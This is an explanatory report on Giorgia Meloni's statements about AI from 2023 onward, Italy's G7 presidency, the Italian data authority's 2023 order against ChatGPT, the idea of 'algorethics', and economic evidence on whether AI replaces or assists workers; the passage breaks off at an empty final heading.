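# Giorgia Meloni's 2023 statements on AI and Italy's preparation for its 2024 G7 presidency

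## Italy, the G7 and AI before the United Nations speech

Giorgia Meloni became prime minister of Italy in October 2022, leading a right-wing coalition whose largest party is her own, Brothers of Italy. On 20 September 2023 she told the United Nations General Assembly that artificial intelligence threatened to replace human abilities, and she asked for worldwide rules on it. She promised to make AI one of the subjects of Italy's 2024 presidency of the G7, a group of seven large democracies.

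Italy already had a reputation on AI when Meloni spoke at the United Nations, because its data protection authority had interrupted ChatGPT's service in the country that spring. The G7 had begun joint work on AI in May. Meloni had already made much the same argument to two other audiences. "Algorethics", her term at the UN for a solution, came from a Franciscan friar.

### The G7 and its presidency

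The members of the G7 are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part, and IET's *G7 nations create working group to establish common AI standards* counts it among the members. CSIS's *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, describes the group as a forum of nations with shared values such as freedom, democracy and human rights, and predicts that a consensus among its leaders will have a big impact on how the world develops and operates AI. The G7 has no founding treaty and no power to legislate, so any such impact has to come from its members' economic and political weight. Its leaders publish a non-binding communiqué, and each government decides whether to act on it.

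The G7 presidency passes to another member each January. Japan held it in 2023 and Italy in 2024. The country holding the presidency hosts the summit, proposes the themes, convenes the ministers and leads the drafting. At a late-night press conference in Hiroshima, which the Italian government published as *President Meloni’s press conference at the G7 Summit* (2023), Meloni announced that Italy would hold its summit in Puglia in mid-June, when it would not clash with the European elections, and named the subjects it would focus on. She declined to reveal the Hiroshima conclusions because it was up to Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, to present them. She also thanked the "sherpas", the leaders' personal negotiators, who had been working on the text for months.

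Those months of negotiation show the limits of the G7 presidency. The country holding it can get a subject discussed and have a first draft written, but every other member has to accept the wording. It also can't require the next presidency to continue with the subject.

### ChatGPT and the Italian data protection authority

AI reached the leaders' agenda in 2023 largely because of ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI had released in November 2022. Within months, it brought generative AI (systems that produce text, images or music on request) to the general public. Around the time of the Hiroshima summit, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that governments were under pressure to act quickly, creators were suing over the use of their material, and OpenAI's chief executive had told US lawmakers that regulation was essential.

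Italy had acted sooner than most. On 30 March 2023 the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, the national data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy while it investigated. It applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The lawyers Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, trace the urgency to heavy media coverage and to a recent breach that had exposed users' personal data and chat queries. They list four findings:

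- OpenAI did not inform people that it was collecting and processing their data.
- It had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its algorithms.
- ChatGPT's answers did not always match the facts, so the personal data in them was inaccurate.
- OpenAI's terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over, but nothing checked anyone's age, and younger children could receive wholly unsuitable answers.

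The Garante concluded that OpenAI had infringed five articles of the GDPR, which cover the basic principles of data processing, its lawfulness, children's consent, what people must be told about the use of their data, and data protection by design. It had restricted OpenAI's data processing but had not banned ChatGPT. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy, and the press worldwide reported a ban.

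The two sides settled the immediate dispute within a month. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), which followed a video conference with OpenAI's managers on 5 April, gave the company until 30 April to meet seven conditions. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used data for training and show it to users before they signed up. It had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead. It had to give people in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a way to object to the use of their data and to have false statements about themselves corrected or, failing that, erased. Users also had to pass an age gate, which at this stage relied on the age they typed in. Two further conditions, with later deadlines, required a media campaign to tell Italians that OpenAI had probably collected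 their data and a plan for real age verification.

OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) quotes the company's spokesman as saying it had "met or clarified" the issues. The authority kept its investigation open, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI 15 million euros. According to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the charges included training without a legal basis, lacking age checks, and failing to run the media campaign as ordered. The court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. According to *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, the judges ruled only on jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law.

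The Garante is independent of the government, so its order against ChatGPT should not be read as Meloni's policy. Parliament elects its four members, and had elected the four who were serving at the time in 2020, two years before Meloni came to power. Reuters' *Italian minister says country's ban on ChatGPT is excessive* reports that Matteo Salvini, her deputy prime minister and the leader of the League, called the order disproportionate. The order was based on concerns about privacy, accuracy and children, not on Meloni's later argument about work and machines replacing human intellect.

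The government had little AI policy of its own at this point. *Tecnologia digitale e intelligenza artificiale* (2023), an inventory compiled in the month of the UN speech by ACLI, an association of Italian Catholic workers, traces the national AI strategy to two documents from 2020 and 2021, under earlier governments. It finds that the current government was mainly occupied with bringing digital technology to firms, citizens and public offices, which accounted for 27% of Italy's post-pandemic recovery plan. Binding rules on AI were to come from the EU, whose institutions were still negotiating the AI Act.

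### From Reykjavik to Hiroshima

Meloni spoke about AI on 16 May 2023 at a Reykjavik summit of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Most of her speech, published by the Italian Government as *President Meloni’s speech at the fourth Council of Europe Summit* (2023), was about Ukraine. She grouped AI with genetic engineering and bioethics as fields that nobody should treat as "free zones without rules". She said progress might stop strengthening human capabilities and begin to replace them, while power and wealth gathered in a few hands. She argued that a world dominated by inequality is not democratic.

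The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima three days later, from 19 to 21 May, and discussed AI at a working lunch of about 80 minutes on the first day. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023) summarizes that lunch and includes the communiqué's passages on digital issues. The leaders agreed that generative AI needed governance in line with G7 values, and they told their ministers to discuss it quickly, under the name "Hiroshima AI Process", and to report back within the year.

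In the communiqué, the leaders conceded that international governance of new digital technologies had "not necessarily kept pace" with the technologies. They set "trustworthy AI" as a common goal but added that members might use different policy instruments to reach it. This allowed the EU to keep writing a binding law and other members to keep favouring voluntary measures. Instead of common rules, the leaders called for "interoperability", meaning that different national frameworks should be able to work together.

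The Hiroshima AI Process had a modest mandate. Ministers were to set up a working group, cooperate with the OECD (the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich economies) and the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental initiative), and hold "discussions on generative AI by the end of this year". The leaders suggested five topics: governance, intellectual property, transparency, foreign information manipulation including disinformation, and responsible use. Employment, the concern Meloni would press hardest at the UN, was not among them, though the list was open-ended and ministers could have added it. Where the communiqué did discuss labour, the G7 (2023) leaders grouped digital change with the green transition and ageing populations, and promised retraining, social protection and what they called active labour market policies.

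Meloni discussed AI at her press conference in Hiroshima on 20 May, although two short government notices about her meetings there, including the Italian Government's *President Meloni at the G7 Summit* (2023), do not mention it. According to the transcript, she told reporters that the leaders had discussed AI "a lot", that she had raised it in Reykjavik before coming, and that progress was "moving quicker than we are". She then made almost the same argument as in Reykjavik, moving from the replacement of human capabilities to growing inequality and then to weakened democracies. She did not mention jobs in either place.

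It is harder to establish what she said to the other leaders in private. The Japanese summary of the lunch names only Kishida and otherwise reports the leaders as a group, so no phrase in the AI text can be traced to Italy. Meloni claimed that many results of the summit were "also the result of our contribution", but her examples were relations with the Global South, supply chains and migration.

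Meloni used the press conference to announce that she was going home before the final day because of floods in Emilia-Romagna, in northern Italy. Her delegation stayed. Her departure did not affect the outcome on AI, which the leaders had settled at lunch the day before. Kishida brought forward her presentation of Italy's presidency, planned for the last session, so that she could give it in person.

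The priorities she listed from that presentation were Ukraine, economic security, energy security, migration and Africa. AI was not among them, although she said in general terms that many of the subjects discussed in Hiroshima would return in 2024 and that Italy cared a lot about AI. Decode39's *Meloni calls for global AI governance ahead of Rome-led G-7* reports that in a television interview recorded in Washington in late July, she wanted AI high on the 2024 agenda and had become worried about the labour market. Her promise to the UN in September was thus a fairly recent addition to Italy's plans.

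The Hiroshima AI Process had also advanced. On 7 September, thirteen days before the UN speech, the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) met online and endorsed an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI. They had expanded their work to include foundation models, the large models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. This work led to a voluntary code of conduct for developers in October. When Meloni told the General Assembly that the world needed governance mechanisms for AI, her government was already working with the other G7 members to design some.

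### Algorethics and the Rome Call

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches ethics at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome, coined "algorethics" in 2018. Rome Call's *Algorethics at the UN* (2023) traces the term to his book *Oracles. Between algorethics and algocracy*, whose subtitle contrasts it with algocracy, or rule by algorithm. Meloni defined it at the UN as ethics for algorithms. Benanti uses it somewhat more broadly, for the study of the ethical, social, political and economic problems that arise as societies rely more on computing. The practical idea is that engineers should build ethical limits into a system while they design it, rather than add them after harm is done.

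The word reached a wider public through the Vatican. Pope Francis first used it in November 2019, at a congress on the dignity of children in the digital world. He used it again in an address for the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia read the address on his behalf on 28 February 2020. The same day, the Academy, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government, through its ministry for innovation, became the first signatories of the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The Call sets out six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Others have signed since, including sixteen at a gathering of eleven world religions in Hiroshima in July 2024.

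Benanti helped write the Rome Call and became scientific director of the RenAIssance Foundation, which promotes it. In the autumn of 2023 the UN appointed him to its advisory body on AI. Shortly afterwards Meloni addressed a committee of her ministers on the digital transition. Decode39's *Meloni vows to address AI ethics as Italy takes G-7 lead* reports that she cited the Rome Call as a starting point for algorethics and thanked Benanti for his contributions.

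The Call was a convenient text for Meloni to cite. It was Italian in origin, the Pope backed it, and its signatories included two large American technology companies and an Italian government with different politics from hers. Its lack of enforcement limits it as a model for the global rules she wanted. Signatories promise to respect its principles, but the Call provides no authority to check compliance and no penalties for violations. The Garante, by contrast, had regulatory powers and a binding law to enforce when it confronted OpenAI.

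## What Meloni said about AI, and how she has repeated it since

Meloni's speech to the General Assembly on 20 September 2023 was mainly about Ukraine, migration and Africa. The passage on AI runs to a little over 200 words in the official English text, *Prime Minister Meloni’s speech at the 78th United Nations General Assembly* (2023), a courtesy translation from the Italian. It comes late in the speech, after she asked the UN to wage war on human traffickers and described the cooperation Italy was offering African countries. She led into it by saying that leaders had to put humankind and human rights back at the centre of their action, and gave four signs that this was no longer happening: invasions, the concentration of wealth, spreading poverty and the return of slavery. She then described AI as a tool that seems likely to improve human well-being but "at a closer look can turn out to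 be a risk".

Meloni acknowledged that AI may offer great opportunities in many fields but did not elaborate. She then promised to put these themes at the centre of the 2024 G7, although she considered them mainly the UN's responsibility. After that, she turned to reform of the Security Council.

### The argument at the United Nations

Her reasoning is compressed, but it has a clear order:

1. Technology is developing much faster than people's capacity to manage its effects.
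2. Progress used to improve human abilities. Where it replaced them, it took over physical tasks and left people free for intellectual and organisational work.
3. AI threatens to replace the intellect, and the consequences for jobs could be devastating.
4. More and more people will no longer be needed.
5. Power and wealth will be in the hands of a few.
6. "This is not a world we want."
7. AI therefore cannot be a "free zone without rules". The world needs governance mechanisms that keep it within ethical limits and at the service of humanity.

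Historians and economists can test her claims about speed and earlier progress now, because they concern the present and the past. Her statements about the intellect, unneeded workers and concentrated wealth are forecasts. Calling such a world bad is a value judgement, and her call for rules depends on both the forecasts and that judgement.

Her history is too simple, because long before ChatGPT, calculators and payroll software took over mental tasks that had once filled whole offices. But this doesn't do much to weaken her argument, which depends on where displaced workers went. People left farms for factories and factories for offices because there was always a lot of work that machines couldn't do, and most of what remained was intellectual. If AI can do that work too, it is hard to say where people would go next. They would run out of places to go only if AI did most intellectual work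 more cheaply than people do, and new work that still requires a human appeared too slowly to replace the lost jobs.

Meloni's wording becomes more certain at the step in her argument that most needs support. In the English text, she says that the intellect "risks being replaced" and that the consequences "could be devastating", but then that more and more people "will no longer be necessary". An employer can give part of a job to a machine and keep the employee for the rest, or lower prices, sell more and hire more people. Replacing human abilities makes people unnecessary only if employers mostly do neither.

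AI could concentrate wealth without putting anyone out of work, by pushing wages down while a few companies kept the profits. Even after heavy job losses, governments could prevent this by taxing the gains and sharing them out. They have more power to prevent it than anything else she forecast.

Her remedy also does not quite fit her premises. If technology is advancing faster than the capacity to manage it, a worldwide agreement is about the slowest response available, because many governments must consent to it. Ethical limits on algorithms also do not obviously protect jobs. A system could satisfy every principle of the Rome Call, including transparency, impartiality and reliability, and still do the work of an entire accounts department. Preventing that, or compensating for it, would take rules on employment, taxation or ownership, and she proposed none at the UN. The earlier part of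 the speech helps explain the mismatch. She was worried about the standing of human beings, with jobs as the most pressing case, and an ethical code is a more natural response to that worry.

In the English translation, Meloni warns against mistaking "this dominion" for a free zone, and "dominion" sounds like a reference to AI's power over people. But in a nearly identical sentence in a message two weeks later, she used the Italian *dominio* to mean a field or domain.

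The passage drew little close discussion at the time. Two days after the speech, a post on a mailing list at the Polytechnic of Turin, *L' "Intelligenza Artificiale" nel discorso di Giorgia Meloni, alle Nazioni Unite* (2023), transcribed it in Italian because its writer had found plenty of press coverage but no analysis of the part on AI. One subscriber replied with an objection to the sentence on algorethics, arguing that Meloni had put all the responsibility on the technology by asking for technologies that respect ethical barriers and for algorithms with ethics. The objection to the wording is fair, because "ethics for algorithms" does not specify which person or company has to answer when an algorithm does harm. Meloni took up that question only later.

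### What she added in the autumn of 2023

On 5 October Meloni opened ComoLake, a conference on digital innovation in Cernobbio, with a video message. Espansione Tv (2023), the event's official broadcaster, published the full Italian text. She repeated her UN argument nearly phrase for phrase, but the consequences she had called potentially "devastating" there were now "unpredictable". She also said the rules had to be global because single nations cannot face the challenge alone. Bruno Frattasi, the head of Italy's cybersecurity agency, gave a more practical reason at the same conference. Decode39's *Rome to lead the charge on AI governance, vows Meloni* reports that he wanted full agreement among states to avoid loopholes.

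Much of the ComoLake message dealt with digital identity, health records, broadband and the need to depend less on other countries for technology. Meloni also spoke of a shortage of people with the skills that the digital era requires. A country can lack programmers while its clerks lose their jobs, so this concern is compatible with her worry about job losses. But she did not say how the two problems fit together or whether workers who lose their jobs could be trained to fill the shortage.

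The same day, she took part in a round table on AI in Granada, on the sidelines of a summit of the European Political Community, a forum of EU and non-EU leaders. The Swedish and Albanian prime ministers, Ulf Kristersson and Edi Rama, chaired the round table. Decode39 mentions her attendance but quotes nothing from the discussion.

The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, held four weeks later on 1 and 2 November, was a more prominent occasion. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had invited politicians, researchers and technology executives. According to La Voce di New York (2023), the participants included the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, and Elon Musk. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which committed them to cooperation and further dialogue. The newspaper considered the declaration rather vague.

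Italy sent its enterprise minister, Adolfo Urso, for the opening, as Decode39's *AI, innovation and industry. Urso in London (waiting for Meloni)* reports. Business24 quotes him as asking for binding rules on complex systems, with risks analysed in advance and clear responsibilities for everyone involved. Meloni arrived for the second day and was the only prime minister of an EU country to attend.

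No full text of her Bletchley speech appears to be public. The Italian government's *President Meloni attends AI Safety Summit* (2023) records only that she attended and met Sunak, so the speech is known from press quotations. The longest are in Il Globo, an Italian newspaper in Australia, and in Italy News Online's *Italy to host AI conference during G7 Presidency*, and their translations sometimes differ. In Il Globo's version, she wants AI that does not replace workers "instead of improving their conditions", which makes no sense. In Italy News Online's version, she asks for AI that complements the workforce and improves its conditions and prospects. She promised to hold an international conference on this subject during Italy's G7 presidency.

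Her claim about jobs was more careful at Bletchley than at the UN. Il Globo quotes her as saying that AI that develops "without rules" brings "a risk" that employers will have no use for a growing number of people, which would gravely harm the fair sharing of wealth. The condition and the word "risk" turn a flat prediction into a warning about what happens if governments do nothing. They also commit her to the view that rules can protect employment, though she does not say in the published quotations which rules would.

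She then listed dangers closer to the summit's theme: opaque decision-making, discrimination, invasions of privacy, and criminal uses ranging from personalised fraud to cyberattacks and weapons. These dangers are easier to regulate than job losses. A regulator can require a bank to explain an automated refusal or a developer to test whether a model helps with a crime, but it is much harder to write a rule against a machine doing someone's job well.

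The two governments gave different weight to AI in their accounts of the meeting between Meloni and Sunak. The UK government's *PM meeting with Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni* (2023) begins with the rapid development of AI and the need to manage its risks to seize its opportunities, and adds that Sunak offered support for Italy's G7 agenda on AI. The Italian government's *President Meloni meets with Prime Minister Sunak at AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with the Middle East and migration and mentions AI last, in one sentence confirming that it would be a central theme of the presidency.

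Meloni gave the fullest version of her argument to a domestic audience a week later, on 9 November, when she chaired the committee that coordinates her ministers' work on the digital transition. The Italian government's *Meeting of the Interministerial Committee for Digital Transition* (2023) lists the ministers for enterprise, health and public administration and representatives of the regions and municipalities among those present. Decode39's account of her speech includes four points that she had omitted or barely mentioned at the UN.

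One was geopolitical rivalry. She said that AI gives an advantage to whoever controls it, as energy always has, and that a race between leaders and laggards can produce tension "if not outright conflict". This rivalry strengthens the case for global rules but also makes them harder to agree on, because a government that fears falling behind has a reason not to restrain its own companies. Meloni's own policy reflects the pressure to compete. In the same speech, Il Globo reports, she announced a fund for Italian AI start-ups and backed creating "national champions" able to compete worldwide. She told the committee that writing rules did not mean working against companies, and that public and private interests are both legitimate but sometimes conflict.

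She also said that the threat to the intellect extends to highly skilled workers. The UN version had left open the possibility that AI would take over only routine office work, in which case a government could respond as governments usually have, by educating more people for demanding jobs. That response fails if the demanding jobs are at risk too.

To support her forecast on wealth, Meloni compared AI with globalisation, which in her view had concentrated wealth at the top and impoverished the middle class. Globalisation gives her a precedent for a change that creates wealth overall but leaves many people worse off. It is a weaker precedent for people becoming unnecessary, because it moved much work to other countries, where people still did it. She also drew a parallel with the pandemic, when supply chains broke and governments learned how little control they had over essential goods and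 how badly they had underestimated the risk.

Finally, she turned to democracy. At Reykjavik and Hiroshima in the spring, she had argued that inequality weakens democracies. In November she warned of a more direct danger, foreign interference at a time when people struggle to tell what is real from what is not. This argument would hold even if her forecasts about work were wrong and AI created more jobs than it destroyed.

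### From Seoul to Evian

During Italy's G7 presidency, Meloni often described AI in terms of what it means to be human. In March 2024 she called it the greatest revolution of the time and an anthropological challenge (Meloni, 2024, *President Meloni’s video message to the event ‘L'Intelligenza Artificiale per l'Italia’*). She had already used the word "anthropological" at Bletchley. On 21 May she sent a message to an online leaders' meeting at the AI Seoul Summit, which the Italian government's *President Meloni’s video message to the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) describes as the first follow-up to Bletchley. Jakhnagiev (2024), of the Italian news agency Vista, quotes her as asking for AI that people control and that has people as its purpose. She expected Pope Francis, whom she had invited to the G7 summit in Puglia, to contribute decisively to a "regulatory, ethical and cultural" framework.

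Jobs remained part of her argument. 9colonne, an Italian news agency, summarises an undated message she sent to a conference on AI and work. She again began with the claim that, for the first time in the history of progress, machines are replacing the intellect. She warned that if nobody governs the change, it could leave workers obsolete, the middle class smaller and society out of balance.

By the summer of 2026 she was addressing the companies as well as other governments. On the last day of that June's G7 summit in Evian, France, the leaders had a working lunch with the heads of AI companies. The executives included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the heads of smaller firms such as Italy's Domyn, according to Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*. The wars in Iran and Ukraine had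 taken up most of the summit. Europeans were especially worried about depending on American AI because a US government order had just led Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from all customers. The lunch was held in private and produced nothing binding, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

Italian readers got Meloni's Evian speech only on 14 September, when the newspaper La Stampa published it. Secolo d'Italia's *Intelligenza artificiale, Meloni mette al muro le big tech* (2026) says that she opened with an experiment to show how hard it has become to tell a person from a machine. She then named three areas for action: employment, responsibility for what autonomous agents do, and digital identity. Euronews' *Dibattito sui limiti dell'AI* (2026) describes her proposal as global standards to protect work, privacy and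 "human sovereignty", under the heading of "technological humanism". She used different vocabulary than in 2023 but still demanded that technology serve people. Spadaro (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale, Meloni mette in guardia*, includes deepfakes and the effects on democracy among her themes, so the worry about telling real from false had become prominent, after being one remark among several in November 2023.

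On 2 July, between the summit and the publication of the speech, Meloni addressed the national congress of UIL, one of Italy's main trade union confederations, in Padua. According to Radiocor's *AI*, a news agency report, she said the danger of "millions of people" being pushed out of the labour market while wealth becomes ever more concentrated was "very real". She asked how to make sure that wealth continues to reach everyone, and how to preserve the social value of work, which she described as a source of dignity, identity and participation in the community as well as income. This clarifies her objection to a world where people are "no longer necessary". On her account, generous benefits would replace their lost income but not the other things work gave them.

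The number of jobs Meloni said were at risk grew over the summer. In a television message broadcast on the programme *Forum* on 9 September, she warned that AI "risks wiping out tens of millions of jobs" and concentrating wealth in a few hands. In the passage that Radiocor quotes, she gives no period, region or source for the figure. Italy has only about 24 million people in work, so the figure makes sense for Europe or the world but not for Italy alone. She had told the UN that the intellect was at risk of being replaced, but she now said without that qualification that this revolution, "unlike all the others", replaces people in the intellect.

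In the television message, Meloni was also more confident about Italy's own role. She said Italy was among the first countries in Europe to have passed a comprehensive law on AI, and AostaCronaca's *Ia, Meloni “Al centro dell’azione di governo* (2026) quotes her as recalling that AI had been a priority of the Italian G7 presidency, with the Pope present. According to another Radiocor report, she described a crossroads between innovation that serves people and innovation that ends up conditioning them, and said her government had chosen the first. She still wanted global rules alongside the national law, and on 12 October, according to Zazoom's *Meloni* (2026), she again called worldwide governance of AI urgent.

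### Who answers for an autonomous agent

Meloni's main new point in 2026 was about liability, and she explained it most fully to the UIL congress. She said AI is moving from tools that respond to commands to agents that plan and act with growing autonomy. An agent keeps working towards its goal after the user stops typing, may involve other agents, and has only the limits that someone has specified. If it causes damage, she said, the fault might lie with the person who gave the first command, the platform or the programmer, and "today nobody is able to give an answer". She argued that under the rule of law there can be no power without responsibility. She told the congress that she had raised this with the heads of the main AI companies and her G7 counterparts, and that she meant to raise it again.

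Two of these statements are overstated. Developers do build limits into agents that users never have to spell out, although such limits can fail. Courts could also rely on ordinary liability law, which already deals with careless users and defective products. That law is harder to apply in the case she describes, in which the user asked for something harmless, each company's component worked more or less as designed, and the damage came from a chain of steps that no person chose. The victim may be unable to prove that anyone was at fault.

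Even so, this is a stronger argument for regulation than the one she made at the UN. It relies only on agents doing things that nobody specifically ordered, not on an employment forecast. It also leads to a definite kind of rule, one that sets in advance who pays, whereas "ethics for algorithms" had left that open. And it meets the objection from the Turin mailing list, since the question is now which person or company is responsible rather than what ethics the machine should have.

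## Whether AI replaces workers or helps them

Meloni's warning about jobs, unlike her argument about liability, depends on whether AI does more to replace workers by taking over their tasks or to help them by making them more productive. The same tool can do both in one office, so people can agree on what AI does and still disagree about how it will affect jobs overall.

### Rival views around the Bletchley summit

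Rishi Sunak, Meloni's host at Bletchley, expected AI to help workers. At the closing press conference, a reporter asked whether leaders should be franker about the risk to jobs. According to Messaggero Veneto's *Sunak, l'intelligenza artificiale deve essere come un copilota* (2023), he acknowledged people's anxiety but called AI a copilot that helps people work faster, and said it had already created 50,000 jobs. He proposed to address the anxiety through education. BBC's *AI summit* lists a new qualification for school leavers in England, which includes some English and maths until age 18, and better technical and adult training.

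The best argument for his view is productivity. A week earlier, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, had argued that higher productivity is the only way to raise living standards over the long term. One of his examples was preparing document bundles for benefits tribunals. A week's work used to produce about 11 bundles, and with AI the same job took less than an hour.

Taken alone, that is replacement, since the software does nearly all the work that used to fill the week. It counts as assistance because the government had a backlog, so the staff could move on to the next cases. An office without a backlog would have to find its staff other work or let them go.

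The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, replied the next day in *AI as Co-Pilot?* (2023) that work had not been on the summit's formal agenda.

By 2026 Sunak, now an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, had moved closer to Meloni's position. Eastern Eye's *AI is already squeezing jobs for young workers, warns Rishi Sunak* reports that company bosses were telling him privately that they could grow without hiring more staff. He wanted to scrap National Insurance, the British tax on wages, and tax company profits instead. He still held to part of the copilot idea. City AM's *Sunak urges rethink on taxing jobs as AI begins to reshape hiring* quotes him as writing that people are far likelier to lose a job to "someone using AI" than to AI itself.

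Elon Musk attended the summit and spoke with Sunak in London that evening. He predicted that "there will come a point where no job is needed", according to Taylor's *Elon Musk says AI will create a future* (2023). He said people could still work for personal satisfaction and everyone would receive a "universal high income". Sunak told him that AI taking jobs was "still a concern", according to Gulf Today's *Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak, 'AI will do everything'* (2023).

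Musk's forecast goes further than Meloni's, yet he thought the result was "probably a good thing". He called AI an equaliser because everyone would have access to it. But having access to AI does not give people a share of its profits, and a universal high income depends on a government willing and able to tax whoever owns the machines. Musk did concede that people without careers might struggle to find meaning, and Meloni made a similar point to the UIL congress in 2026.

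Maurizio Sacconi, a former Italian labour minister who chairs the steering committee of the labour studies association ADAPT, argued in Bollettino ADAPT's *Il mio canto libero* (2023) that people in large companies and public offices avoid responsibility because they fear breaking compliance rules. They prefer algorithms that prescribe behaviour, or laws so detailed that officials have nothing left to decide. In his view, AI can then replace them, when it could have helped them analyse data and make decisions. Sacconi wanted workers to have more say and responsibility, and he preferred negotiated agreements to rigid laws because the parties can adapt the agreements.

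This explains well why some jobs are easy to automate, but it is less useful to a translator or programmer who takes full responsibility for work that AI can do at a fraction of the price. Few employees can redesign their own jobs anyway.

### Earlier machines and mental work

In a 2003 paper, long before ChatGPT, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane studied American jobs between 1960 and 1998 and argued that computers replace people in mental and manual tasks that follow explicit rules, but help them with problem-solving and complex communication. They found that computerisation within industries, occupations and levels of education was associated with a decline in routine work, both mental and manual, and a rise in non-routine mental work.

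The research confirms that Meloni's account of history is too simple, but it also suggests a better version of her premise. A conventional program can do a mental task only if a programmer can write out the steps. A language model learns from examples, so it can summarise a contract or draft a complaint without anyone writing rules for the task. *L'impatto dell'IA sull'economia* (2026), by economists at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, makes a similar distinction, arguing that AI, unlike earlier innovations, reaches the core of cognitive work.

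Meloni's worry about where displaced workers would go still stands after this correction, because AI can now do some of the non-routine mental work that computers had made more valuable. But the same history gives a reason to doubt it, because computers took over many clerical tasks without making office workers as a group unnecessary.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical office of ten people, AI takes over 40% of the working hours, so six people can produce the same output. If demand for that output then grows by two thirds, the office needs ten people again (6 × 5/3 = 10).

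Suppose each person earns €40,000 and customers originally pay the office €600,000 a year. The money left after wages covers rent, the AI supplier's bill and profit.

| Case | People needed | Revenue | Wages | Wages as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | €600,000 | €400,000 | 67% |
| With AI, same demand | 6 | €600,000 | €240,000 | 40% |
| With AI, demand up two thirds, same price | 10 | €1,000,000 | €400,000 | 40% |
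| With AI, demand up two thirds, price down 40% | 10 | €600,000 | €400,000 | 67% |

Whether four people lose their jobs depends on demand. If a 40% price cut brought in only 20% more business, the office would need about seven people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) likewise says that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in real occupations, depending partly on how strongly demand responds.

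The wage share falls to 40% whether the office dismisses four people or dismisses nobody and keeps its old price. In the second case, all ten workers still earn what they did before, and the extra €400,000 goes to the owners and their suppliers. In the last row, customers get the gain through lower prices. Wealth can therefore concentrate without job losses, and a government that watches only the unemployment rate would miss it.

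Evidence from a single office can also be misleading, because if the office took its extra customers from a competitor, the lost jobs are at the competitor.

### Young workers in the United States

The most detailed evidence of possible replacement comes from records from ADP, an American payroll company. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same set of firms, which had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how far a language model could take over or speed up their tasks, then divided the ranking into fifths.

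Employment in the sample grew overall between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. It rose by about 6% across all occupations and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). That gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

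Most of the adjustment came from firms hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI. Young people already in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. If this is the start of what Meloni feared, the first people to become "no longer necessary" are those who were never hired, and layoff counts do not include them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried to distinguish AI replacing workers from AI helping them, using Anthropic's records of what people ask its model Claude to do. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to Claude. It did not fall in the same way in occupations where users mostly work alongside Claude, and employment of workers over 40 grew modestly in those occupations.

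It is much less certain how much of the gap AI caused. Employment of young workers fell by about 18 percentage points more in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference shrank to 9 points. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The adjustment for education is hard to interpret. Graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons, or AI may be especially good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment hides part of AI's effect.

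There are other reasons for caution. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, although the gap had returned to roughly its earlier level by November 2022. The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms, and the divergence is weaker in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarize the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, where they call the results descriptive patterns and say they cannot yet tell definitively whether AI is the cause.

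A newer study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), used the US government's household survey to examine unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class enters the labour market. Their unemployment did not spike compared with previous summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The study also counted graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking or not yet started, and again found no significant increase.

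The two results are compatible. When a graduate cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop instead, employment in exposed occupations is lower, but the graduate is not unemployed. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses among the young, leaving their total employment down by about 2%. That would be a loss for people who had trained for other careers, though a much smaller one than Meloni predicted. Household surveys also cover too few recent graduates to rule out a moderate effect.

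### Chatbots in Danish workplaces

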